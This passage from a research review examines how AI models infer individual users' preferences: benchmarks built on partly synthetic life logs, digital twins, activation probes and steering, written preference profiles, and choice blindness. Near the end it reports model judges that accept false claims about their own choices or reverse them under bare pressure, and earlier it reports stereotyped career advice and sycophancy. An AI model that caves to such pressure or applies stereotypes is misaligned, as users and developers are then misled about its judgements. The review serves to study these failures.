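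The persona contains basic facts, such as age band and occupation, and the person's self-description. Without any information about the person, the 54 models averaged 34.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and all scored between 32.5% and 36.6%. The newest models are therefore hardly better than small older ones at guessing what people in general would say, but they are much better at using a record of one person's life. This result is less encouraging because the record is not entirely real.

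About half the events in each log are synthetic. The volunteers' own entries had gaps, so the researchers used GPT-5 mini to fill them. The model first condensed a person's 100 survey answers into a summary that named no question or option. It then used the summary to invent events that would show the person's preferences through behaviour, such as a late dinner or a postponed errand. The volunteers reviewed a sample of these events and confirmed that the record still felt like a plausible period of their own life. But a model that reads the full log is partly reading clues that another model generated from the survey answers.

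The researchers reran four models on the real events alone.

| Model | No log | Real events only | Full log with synthetic events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion parameters | 36.0% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 35.2% | 30.8% | 32.8% |

The full log raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 14.4 points, but the real events alone raised it by only 3.4, so about three quarters of the gain depended on the synthetic events. This casts some doubt on Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the synthetic events add detail to a signal that was already there. The smaller number of real events doesn't seem to explain the difference. Gemini scored 47.8% with just the first 14 days of the mixed log, which cover at most half of the period and so should contain no more events than all the real entries together.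 The researchers did not publish a real-events-only score for GPT-6 Astra, but it would probably be well below the model's reported 55.0%.

The 73.2% calls for even more caution because, in that condition, the model receives the same summary of the survey answers that was used to invent the events. The figure measures how well a model can recover specific answers from a vague description of them, which is a useful skill for a system that works from written profiles, but not how well a model can write such a profile from someone's behaviour.

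The volunteers answered the survey questions only once, so the retest ceiling is unknown. Zhang and colleagues treat each person's answers as a perfect standard, which sets the ceiling at 100%, but people change their answers to questions like these. If the volunteers would have repeated 80% of their answers, GPT-6 Astra's score from the full log closes about 44% of the gap between its no-memory score and the ceiling. If they would have repeated only 65%, it closes two thirds. The researchers also don't report a baseline that uses the most common answer among the volunteers, which would be a better population baseline than a model's guess.

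JARVIS-Bench also tested whether models could tell when a person would have welcomed help. Volunteers had marked such moments in their logs and explained why. The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of offers that were welcome with the share of welcome moments that the model identified. Across all 254 moments, ten models that read the log as text scored between 53.8% and 70.5%. Volunteers wanted help at 111 of these moments, so a program that always offered it would score about 61%, better than several of the models. GPT-5 scored 64.3%, and its reason for offering help matched the volunteer's only 38.7% of the time.

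### Interviews, digital twins and two measures of accuracy

Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews and measured how often the interviewees matched their own earlier answers when retested. They report *normalised accuracy*, which is the agents' accuracy divided by that rate. It was 85% in the first version of the study, which used GPT-4o, and is 87% with Opus 5.5. The two versions may not be strictly comparable, but two years of better models seem to have changed the result very little.

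A year later, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a mega-study now titled *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*. They built *digital twins*, language models that imitate particular people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared the twins' answers with the people's in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The paper's first version reported an accuracy of about 75%, but the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only about 0.2.

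These results can both be right because accuracy and correlation measure different things. Accuracy measures how close a guess is to someone's answer. Correlation, when researchers calculate it across people for a single question, shows whether the twins of people who answer higher than average also answer higher than average. In this invented example, six people rate a statement from 1 to 7. Accuracy gives partial credit, so an answer that is off by one point on the six-point range loses a sixth of the credit.

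| Invented person | First answer | Answer two weeks later | Twin's guess | Always guessing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy | | 92% | 83% | 83% |
| Correlation with first answer | | 0.85 | 0.22 | none |

The twin's normalised accuracy is 83/92, or about 91%, but a program that answers 5 for everyone does equally well without using any information about individuals. Most people are close to the average, so most of the accuracy comes from predicting the average. The correlation excludes that shared part and shows how poorly the twin predicts differences between people.

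Some of the accuracy that Park and colleagues report also comes from answers many people share. Always naming the most common answer gives a normalised accuracy of 75%. Demographic facts bring it to 76% and the interviews to 87%. The interviews made a real difference, but someone who sees only the 87% would greatly overestimate it.

Inconsistent answers also lower correlations, but they can't explain a correlation as low as 0.2. If people's repeated answers to a question correlate at 0.5, a model that perfectly predicted each person's typical answer would still reach about 0.7, the square root of 0.5. For 0.2 to be the best possible score, repeated answers would have to correlate at only 0.04, meaning people answered almost at random.

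The two projects also used different kinds of questions. A long interview about someone's life is likely to touch on religion, family and politics, which the General Social Survey also covers. Answers to 500 earlier questions may be much less useful for predicting how a person will react to a new experiment on hiring software. The twins in the 2025 study also ran on models that are now more than a year old. The study's 2026 revision reports that twins rely on stereotypes, vary too little from one person to the next, and behave more rationally than the people they imitate. GPT-4o likewise predicted more rational choices between gambles than people made.

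A correlation of 0.2 may still be useful to a market researcher who wants to predict the average response of thousands of people, because errors about individuals can partly cancel out. Averaging doesn't help with Ana's feed, which depends on guesses about her alone.

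## What models represent internally about a user's preferences

A model that picks the right story for Ana may have inferred something about her or applied a stereotype that happens to fit, and its answers often look the same in both cases. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text.

### Reading activations and changing them

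A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity off a model's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents that a reader dislikes alarmism. They run it on thousands of conversations with readers whose tastes they know and record the activations for each as a list of numbers, h. They then fit a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that the score

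w·h + b

is positive for readers who dislike alarmism and negative for the rest. If the scores are also right for new readers, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

A probe can detect a preference even if the model hasn't inferred it. For example, if readers who dislike alarmism often write "calm down", a probe could identify them from activations that merely record those words. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) recommends comparing every probe's accuracy with a *floor*, the accuracy that simple features of the text give on their own. The floor serves the same purpose for probes as the population baseline does for predictions.

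A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. The model might represent Ana's dislike of alarmism and still recommend whatever is popular. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers need a *causal intervention*. They leave the text alone, change the activations to indicate a liking for alarmism, and check whether the recommendations change to match. They should also try a random change of the same size, because a large enough change may alter the output whatever it represents.

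### Beliefs about a traveller

Tsvilodub and colleagues applied both methods to the flight task. They compared the original 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with a version trained on correct answers and another trained on the Bayesian Assistant's educated guesses. In their study, a "belief" is a set of probabilities about what the user wants, such as a 70% chance that she strongly prefers short flights. They set four requirements for a model to count as a Bayesian decision maker.

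| Requirement | Measure | Oracle-taught | Bayesian-taught | Did the Bayesian-taught model meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act like a Bayesian | Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant | 69% | 84% | Yes |
| Represent the right beliefs | Mismatch between decoded and correct beliefs (0 is perfect) | 0.40 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Act on those beliefs | Correct response to an injected belief | 52% | 77% | In part |
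| Turn beliefs into choices correctly | Gain from calculating the choice outside the model | 9 points | 2 points | In part |

The oracle-taught model met only the first two requirements. The untrained model met none, and its agreement with the Bayesian Assistant was close to the 33% expected by chance.

For the second requirement, the researchers trained probes to read the model's probabilities for each of the user's four weights. Up to about layer 15 of 42, the probes did no better than treating every weight as equally likely, which gives a mismatch of 0.62 to 0.77 depending on the feature. Between layers 15 and 25, the probes became able to read these probabilities in both trained models but not in the untrained one. All three models received the same conversations, so the wording alone can't explain the difference.

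To test whether the model acts on its beliefs, the researchers injected new ones. For the belief that a user wants short flights, they averaged the activations from the 500 training conversations with the strongest evidence for it. They then blended this average in equal parts with the activations at layers 18 to 25 for 32 tokens, starting where the user gives feedback.

Suppose the model was about to recommend a cheap 14-hour flight over an expensive 8-hour one. It should switch to the shorter flight if the injected belief would make the Bayesian Assistant switch, and otherwise stay with the cheap one. The score is the average of the model's accuracy on cases where the Assistant would switch and its accuracy on cases where it wouldn't, so a model that ignored the injection would score 50%.

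The Bayesian-taught model scored 77%, and injecting a random pattern of the same size hardly affected it. When it failed to switch correctly, it usually kept its old recommendation. The oracle-taught model scored 52%, which suggests that it barely uses the beliefs that probes can read from it. Even in the Bayesian-taught model, the injection stopped working in the upper layers, although probes could still read the belief there.

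When the researchers injected the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs into the oracle-taught model, its score rose from 52% to 61%. Doing the reverse lowered the Bayesian-taught model's score from 77% to 61%. The Bayesian-taught model therefore seems both to have better beliefs and to use them better.

For the last requirement, the researchers used the Bayesian Assistant's formula to calculate the best flight from the beliefs that the probes had decoded. For the Bayesian-taught model, this raised agreement with the Assistant only from 84% to 86%, so the model's own choices were already about as good as its beliefs allowed. For the oracle-taught model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it represented more about the user than its recommendations reflected. Because the calculation happened outside the model, it can't show that the model follows the same steps.

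No single place in the model seems to hold the belief. Changing one layer at one token had no effect. The researchers also blocked some of the connections through which the model uses earlier text. Agreement fell from 84% to 56% when the model could use only the latest feedback and an estimate carried forward, and to 68% when it could use feedback from every round but not carry an estimate forward. The model seems to rely more on reviewing all the evidence at the end than on keeping a running estimate.

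The injection worked less well in Llama 3.1 and had almost no effect in Qwen 2.5. But after Bayesian teaching, Qwen's activations contained much more information about the user than its ratings did. Its ratings of the user led to the right flight only 36% of the time, while flights calculated from the beliefs decoded from its activations matched the Bayesian Assistant's choice 80% of the time. Since the Assistant is right 81% of the time, the decoded beliefs must have led to the right flight at least 61% of the time.

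### A chatbot's assumptions about its user

Research on chatbots has mostly examined their guesses about users' demographics, which are easier to check than guesses about preferences. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The probes were right 94–98% of the time. When they changed the model's activations to indicate a different kind of user, its answers changed as intended in 93–100% of cases. One such edit changed what the model wrote about flights to Hawaii.

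Garg reanalysed the probing results and found that a classifier using only the wording of the conversations reached 92–98% accuracy. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal each attribute, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents its user. The interventions are better evidence because they show that these directions in the activations can affect the answers. But editing the activations to make a model write for a wealthy user doesn't prove that the model had inferred the user's wealth before the edit.

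A later study makes the wording explanation less likely. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on conversations in which users described themselves explicitly, with phrases like "I'm a woman", then applied them to users who mentioned only a name, a job or a hobby. In Qwen3 14B, the probe's gender predictions for each occupation correlated at 0.87 with the share of women in that occupation. A probe that had only learned to detect the phrases in its training data could not have produced this correlation.

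These representations are stereotypes, and they can affect advice. GPT-5 declined over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", but when its stored notes listed a sport associated with men, it recommended stereotypically male jobs 83% of the time. If Ana mentions that she lifts weights, a model might suggest different careers because most weightlifters are men, even though that isn't evidence of what work she would enjoy.

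A model can also assume something false about a user, and a probe trained on users' true attributes may miss that assumption. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, measured *revealed beliefs*, which are assumptions that show in a model's answers. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1, called a decoder, to answer questions about the original's activations. On real conversations, the decoder's answers about the 8-billion-parameter model matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the gender that the model assumed 73% of the time.

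With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the decoder was right about real users' gender only 47% of the time. That was more accurate than asking the model directly, but no better than guessing at random if men and women were equally common. Choi and colleagues also found that a decoder using a single middle layer could identify users' attributes, but changing the activations until the decoder gave a different reading had little effect on the model's behaviour.

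The work closest to preferences is about what models assume a user wants from a reply. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to score how much a user was seeking validation, objective information and other things. They then trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.72 to 0.85. Changing the activations along most of the directions the probes had learned made the models more or less sycophantic, as the researchers had predicted, but strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity had the opposite effect.

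The labels for these probes came from the models' own statements. The results suggest that a model's stated assumptions about a user correspond to something that affects its answers, but they don't show that the assumptions are right. Cheng and colleagues found that people asking the same question expect objective information more often from an AI than from another person. The models did not account for this difference, so a model may represent and act on a preference the user doesn't have.

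### Wellbeing and shared preferences

Other researchers have looked for representations of what people like in general. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, which includes a utilitarianism task of judging which of two scenarios is more pleasant. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024), Freire, Tan and Gleave turned each scenario into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises a text. They found the direction along which the embeddings varied most and fitted a simple model to learn which end was more pleasant.

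In some models, this one direction was about as accurate as BERT-large, an older model that scored 74.6% after training on the whole dataset. With enough directions, larger models did at least as well as smaller ones. Models thus seem to learn a concept of pleasantness from ordinary training on text. It is a crude measure of wellbeing, since people also value unpleasant things, and pleasant scenarios may simply contain more cheerful words. It also doesn't capture how Ana's preferences differ from anyone else's.

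Accuracy is lower when the task is to identify which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, found that a linear probe on a 2.6-billion-parameter model was right 61.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. The paper's first version had reported 95.2% for a more complex classifier, but that test always showed the preferred reply first, and the classifier had learned to favour the first reply. With both orders taken into account, its accuracy was 64.7%.

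Some studies include larger models but examine the model's own preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B chose. The probes also predicted choices on new topics, and changing Gemma's activations along the probe's direction changed its choices. A researcher who finds a "preference direction" in a conversation with Ana would therefore have to check whether it represents Ana's preference or the model's, ideally by testing users who want things the model would not choose.

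There is less evidence that models form a representation specific to one person. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, looked for such representations in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They switched off individual *attention heads*, which are components that move information between parts of a text, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting a particular user's writing. They called the heads with the largest effect "preference heads".

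That test can't show whether a head handles personal taste or a general skill, because switching off a head that handles grammar would also make the predictions worse. Amplifying the heads' effect often improved personalised news headlines, but for academic titles it scored below all three comparison methods on every measure, in all three models. A better test would check whether a head matters more when the model has the right user's history than when it has someone else's.

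*UPSHIFT* (2026) hypothesizes that a user's corrections, averaged over many conversations, leave a stable direction in the model's activations that points toward replies the user would like. Testing one user's direction on another user chosen at random would show whether it reflects the first user's taste or just better writing.

### What internals add to behavioural tests

Looking inside a model can help find the cause of a bad recommendation. If probes find nothing about Ana's dislike of alarmism, the model may need better evidence or better training. If they find it but the recommendations don't reflect it, asking her more questions won't help, but ordinary software might calculate the choice from the decoded preference. Behavioural tests can sometimes reveal the same problem, as when using models' stated beliefs about a traveller to choose flights gave better results than the models'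 own recommendations. But the Qwen result shows that a model's answers can leave out information that its activations contain.

Changing a model's internal representations can show that it made a correct prediction for the wrong reason. Suppose a model correctly predicts that Ana will skip football stories. Researchers could change its representation of her gender without changing her reading history. If the model then predicts that she will read football stories, its original prediction relied at least partly on a gender stereotype.

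Neither method can show that Ana really holds an inferred preference, because a model's mistaken belief about her can be as easy to read and as influential as a correct one. Only her own choices or answers can confirm it. Probes also need labelled examples, and labels for real people are uncertain for the same reasons that their preferences are hard to infer.

The best evidence that a model forms and uses beliefs about an individual comes from a 9-billion-parameter model trained for a task with four features and simulated users. A news reader's preferences aren't a short list of weights, and a larger model may represent them in a way that a linear probe can't read. Companies that use models such as Claude or GPT through a paid service can't see the activations, so the models' developers would have to run these tests. For now, internal evidence can help explain the result of a behavioural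 test but can't replace the test.

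## Tests of written explanations

Few companies can inspect the activations of the models they use, but anyone can read what a model writes. In a system like the BlueSky interview, the text also matters more than anything inside the model, because the software that ranks Ana's posts uses only the text. Researchers have therefore tested written descriptions in two ways, which sometimes give different results. They measure how well the text predicts new choices, and they ask the people it describes whether it is right.

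### Predicting choices from the text alone

In a *reconstruction test*, one model reads some of a person's choices and describes the preferences behind them. A second model sees only the description and predicts the person's other choices. Suppose the first model sees which of forty articles Ana read or skipped, and writes that she likes local stories and skips alarmist ones. The second model uses that sentence to predict which of ten other articles she read. The description should do badly if it is too vague or if it describes a coincidence in the first forty decisions. It should be credited only with how much it improves the second model's accuracy compared with guessing without it.

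Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, used this test to search for good descriptions. AI companies sometimes train a model with a *constitution*, a list of written principles for judging responses. Findeis and colleagues worked backwards from people's judgements to the principles. They looked for the list of at most n principles that would let a model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible, in four stages:

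1. A model reads a pair of texts and the person's choice, then proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each principle to all the pairs, and software counts how often it favours the text that the person chose.
4. Software discards principles that don't help or rarely apply, and keeps the best few.

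The third stage, which tests the proposed principles, was needed to pick out the good ones. The researchers made up a set of choices based on arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry. With the finished constitutions, GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced 87% of these choices. When the researchers skipped the testing and picked principles at random, it reproduced only 52%, which is close to chance.

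The researchers then used real majority votes on which of two AI responses was better. GPT-4o wrote each constitution from 65 pairs and used it to predict the votes on 65 others. They also ran the test with every vote reversed, to imitate someone who wants the opposite of what most people want.

| Votes to predict | GPT-4o without a constitution | GPT-4o with a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Real votes | 73% | 68% |
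| Reversed votes | 27% | 66% |

The constitution slightly lowered accuracy on the real votes, probably because GPT-4o already knew what people usually like and a short list left some of that out. It raised accuracy much more on the reversed votes, where GPT-4o's knowledge of usual preferences led it to the wrong answers. A written description is therefore most useful for people with unusual preferences, and a test on people with typical preferences could show no benefit.

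The evidence on real individuals is much more limited. Findeis and colleagues picked two users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, because their preferences differed. One had made twelve choices and the other nine. Averaged over six runs, the users' own constitutions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 83% to 93% for the first user and from 89% to 94% for the second. That is about one extra correct choice for the first user and half a choice for the second. The researchers tested these constitutions on the same choices GPT-4o had read to write them, so the result is little evidence of how well they would predict new choices.

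Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle can match people's choices even if nobody followed it, and their software displays this warning with every constitution it produces. In Chatbot Arena data, the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the choices it applied to. Hardly anyone wants an overly long response, but longer responses may contain more of what people do want.

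### How much of a person fits in a profile

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) ran reconstruction tests on a much larger scale in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's ratings, such as whether comments were toxic, and wrote a *value profile* with entries like "High tolerance for offensive language". A smaller model, Gemma 2, then predicted the person's other ratings from the profile. The researchers had trained Gemma for this on other people's profiles and ratings.

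They measured Gemma's loss, which is lower when it assigns higher probabilities to the ratings people actually gave. They then calculated how much of the useful information in the original ratings was still there in the profile:

share kept = (loss with no information − loss with the profile) / (loss with no information − loss with the original ratings)

Suppose Gemma's loss is 1.00 with no information about Ana, 0.90 with her earlier ratings and 0.93 with only her profile. The profile then keeps 0.07 of the 0.10 improvement, or 70%. The actual share was above 70% in all four large datasets, although the "raters" in one of them are thousands of abstract values, rights and duties. Profiles also predicted ratings better than demographic facts did in four of the five datasets that had both. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

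This percentage is a share of the improvement Gemma gets from seeing a person's ratings. If the ratings barely improve its predictions, a profile that keeps 70% of that improvement barely helps either. Many of the profiles may also not have been very personal. The researchers sorted raters into eight groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile. On political opinions and toxicity, these shared profiles predicted ratings about as well as individual ones, and even with only two groups, they kept more than half of the useful information. A profile in these datasets mostly shows which type of rater someone is. Shared profiles kept much less of the information about hate speech and moral judgements, so personal detail may matter more there.

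Sorensen and colleagues also checked whether Gemma was interpreting the profiles in an ordinary way. They chose pairs of profiles that led Gemma to very different predictions on the same question, then asked Gemini to match each profile to its prediction. For example, Gemini might have to decide whether a profile stressing individual liberty or one stressing the collective good went with the prediction that the rater would call refusing a vaccine moral. Gemini was right 80–96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by chance. The profiles were therefore not a code that only Gemma could interpret. But the researchers had picked the pairs with the largest differences, so subtler ones might be harder to match.

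A description can predict choices well and still give the wrong reason for them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between pairs of AI responses, such as whether one used emojis. A language model then described each difference in words. Using about four of these features per pair, a simple formula for predicting which response people preferred achieved 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over chance. The formula used the network's numbers rather than the written descriptions, so this was not a full reconstruction test. Some raters had also written reasons for their choices. In a sample of 5,000 choices, at least one of the pair's four features matched the rater's reason 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from the rest.

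In the same dataset, a response that emphasised environmental sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request, so the raters were probably rejecting advice they hadn't asked for. A dislike of environmentalism seems less likely, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

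A model given "dislikes advice about sustainability" would still do well in a reconstruction test on this dataset, but it would make a mistake if someone asked which washing machine uses the least water.

### Training a model to give reasons

In those studies, the models explained choices that people had already made. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to write its reasons before predicting what share of people would take a gamble. One problem offered a choice between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92.

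For each problem, a small model, Qwen 2.5, wrote twelve answers, each with reasoning and a prediction. The main part of an answer's score was

1 − |predicted share − actual share|

If 71% of people took the gamble and the model predicted 60%, its answer scored 0.89. The score measured only the accuracy of the prediction, not whether the reasoning before it was true. Training made higher-scoring answers more likely. The model had calculated expected values from the start, and after training it also wrote more about psychological factors and biases.

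On new problems, the model's predictions were typically off by about 12 percentage points. Two versions of the same model that had learned to give only the number, without any reasoning, were equally accurate. The written reasons gave researchers an explanation to read but did not measurably improve the predictions.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the human choices with those of a program that always takes the option with the higher expected value. After training on these, the model's reasoning changed to match. This is better evidence than plausibility alone, because the researchers knew what had produced the choices, but it is an easy case, since the model was already calculating expected values. Wang argues about this kind of work that when the choices come from people, reasoning that supports a good prediction may not be why anyone chose as they did. The model also predicted only the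 behaviour of groups, so its reasons can't show why a particular person took a gamble.

### From weights to words

Wojtowicz and colleagues took a different approach, in which the software that predicts someone's choices also produces the description. Their method, *weights to words*, reduces the 4,096 numbers that describe each option to ten or fifteen qualities that have names. For films, it works like this:

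1. Software picks 100 pairs of films, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons to choose each film over the other.
3. The model merges the reasons into themes and then into named qualities, and describes the low and high ends of each. For "emotional depth", its example of a low-scoring film is the parody *Meet the Spartans*, and its high-scoring example is *The Color Purple*.
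4. The model compares pairs of films on each quality, in both orders, and a Bradley–Terry formula turns the verdicts into scores.
5. For each quality, software finds the weighted combination of the 4,096 numbers that best reproduces the scores.

The software represents the difference between two films as ten numbers and learns how much weight a viewer puts on each. It can also express those weights in a sentence such as "You aren't into action intensity". The sentence describes the weights accurately to the extent that the label fits the quality being measured, but the weights may still be wrong about the viewer.

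The researchers tested the method in two preregistered studies, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people picked which of two films they would rather watch right away. Each person made 20 choices, and the software predicted each choice from the other 19.

About a third of the people in each study only made choices. For them, the researchers compared the ten named qualities with ten random combinations of the 4,096 numbers (a random projection). Predictions from the named qualities were 8.1 percentage points more accurate on the dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate on the films. This is clear evidence that the language model had found qualities that matter to people.

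A random projection is a weak baseline, though, because it mixes unrelated features together. The researchers also compared the named qualities with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the ten combinations of features along which the options differ most. The named qualities did better on the dilemmas and about as well on the films. For the films, therefore, the model's knowledge of people's reasons made the predictions easier to understand than those from principal component analysis, but not more accurate.

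### Better-liked summaries that predicted no better

The remaining participants saw three of the software's inferences after each choice. Some could only keep or remove each one. Others could move it along a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The software averaged these responses into a list of weights, θ̄, and then chose the final weights, θ, that minimised

(misfit to the person's choices) + (λ/2)·|θ|² + (μ/2)·|θ − θ̄|²

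The second term discourages extreme weights. The third pulls the result towards what the person said, and a larger μ makes the pull stronger.

At the end, each person compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their edits and one that didn't. They also rated a prediction from each version. Positive ratings in the table favour the version with the edits.

| Study | How people edited | Change in accuracy, in points | Rating of the summary | Rating of the prediction |
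|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Moral dilemmas | Five-step scale | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films | Five-step scale | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

People who could keep or remove inferences about films clearly preferred the edited summary, by a wider margin than either group in the dilemma study. Yet their edits didn't help the software predict their choices. The measured change was −0.7 points, the only result that wasn't statistically significant. Given its size, the true change was probably between about −2 and +1 points, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large improvement.

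The accuracy figures in the table also slightly overstate the benefit of the edits. The researchers calculated them with values of λ and μ that they tuned afterwards, but people judged summaries made with the original values. With those values, the edits changed accuracy on films by +0.1 points for the keep-or-remove group and +0.5 for the other group, and neither change was significant. Both groups of film viewers therefore preferred summaries that were not significantly better at predicting their choices.

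One likely reason is that people recognised their own edits. If a viewer has just deleted "You love action intensity" several times, a summary that still includes it will look wrong to her, even if her choices support it. The ratings of the predictions are more convincing, because they concerned specific new pairs of films, usually pairs on which the two versions disagreed. But each person rated only one prediction from each version, which is much less evidence than 20 choices.

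### Why agreement is weak evidence

People often agree with descriptions that would fit almost anyone, a tendency psychologists call the *Barnum effect*. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed each of them a supposedly individual assessment. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. All the students had received the same text, which Forer had taken mostly from an astrology book. It described them, for example, as sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved.

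A model could easily write a description of Ana that fits most readers, such as that she wants trustworthy news but sometimes enjoys something lighter. Ana would agree with it, but a reconstruction test would reveal the problem, because the description would predict her choices no better than it would predict other readers' choices.

People can also agree with specific claims that are false. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reviews research on *choice blindness*, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the alternative. In the classic experiment, published by Petter Johansson and colleagues in 2005, people chose between photographs of two faces, and the experimenters secretly switched the chosen photograph for the other. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of cases. Many who didn't notice gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had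 never made.

These mistakes can last. In related experiments, people who had explained why they chose a face they had actually rejected tended to favour that face later, and people whose political answers had been secretly reversed changed how they intended to vote. A false description of Ana might therefore become truer after she agrees with it. If researchers asked whether she agreed before testing the description on her choices, the model could score well because its description had changed her mind.

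People can misjudge the reasons for their own choices. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position. They talked about differences in quality that didn't exist. They would presumably have agreed with a model that explained their choice by saying they cared about quality.

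### Swapped choices between AI responses

Wu repeated the choice-blindness experiment with the kind of judgement that AI companies collect to train chatbots. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. After some of these choices, a new page showed the chosen response by itself and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, labelled as the participant's choice.

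Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. Some wrote justifications based entirely on the response they had rejected. One participant had chosen a response explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The response swapped in for it described Lucifer itself as a planet, and as the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

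Other justifications were too vague to trace to either response. A few matched the original choice, which suggests those people partly remembered it even though they didn't object.

The 91% figure probably overstates how often people missed the swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person wrote that it wasn't the response they had chosen, and a paid worker who suspects a glitch may just carry on. Some awareness of the swaps showed in 40% of participants. Nine of them described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had never objected during the task.

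Participants also didn't care much about these choices. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of the pairs must have been close. In earlier experiments on moral attitudes, people noticed 33–50% of reversals. Ana would probably object if a model wrote that she loves fabricated news. She is more likely to accept a wrong claim about how much foreign coverage she wants, which is the kind of detail an interview is meant to find out.

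Wu tested whether people notice when a single choice changes. Approving a description of oneself in an elicitation system is a different task, but it depends on a similar ability. The user has to compare what the model wrote with what they remember wanting, and the text may be long, fluent and presented as based on their own answers.

### The same trick on model judges

A developer might try to avoid these problems by having a language model check the description in the user's place. Wu also tested fifteen models as judges, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Each model picked the better of two responses and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly thanked it for preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to say more.

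Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the experimenter, accepting the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. The models had an advantage over the human participants because they could reread their first answer in the conversation.

When Wu had the models give only their choice, without reasons, four of them accepted the false claim significantly more often. The largest increase was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. These four had apparently relied on matching the claim against their earlier reasons. Six others still caught nearly every false claim.

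The results were very different when the experimenter reported the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Across the thirteen models that took the proper version of this test, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. The experimenter offered no argument that might have made changing the choice reasonable.

A model judge's approval of a description is therefore also weak evidence, especially if the conversation makes clear which answer the developer hopes for. Newer models may be less swayed by such cues, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of late 2026.

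### What people have authority over

Ana's opinion of her own profile still matters. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people change their own value profiles, since a profile is only a guess. They compare this to *reflective equilibrium*, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should adjust their general principles and their particular judgements until the two fit together. The profile states general principles inferred from a person's ratings, and the person then decides whether to stand by them. So far, they have tested only how well the profiles predict ratings, and have left for later whether people feel that the profiles represent them.

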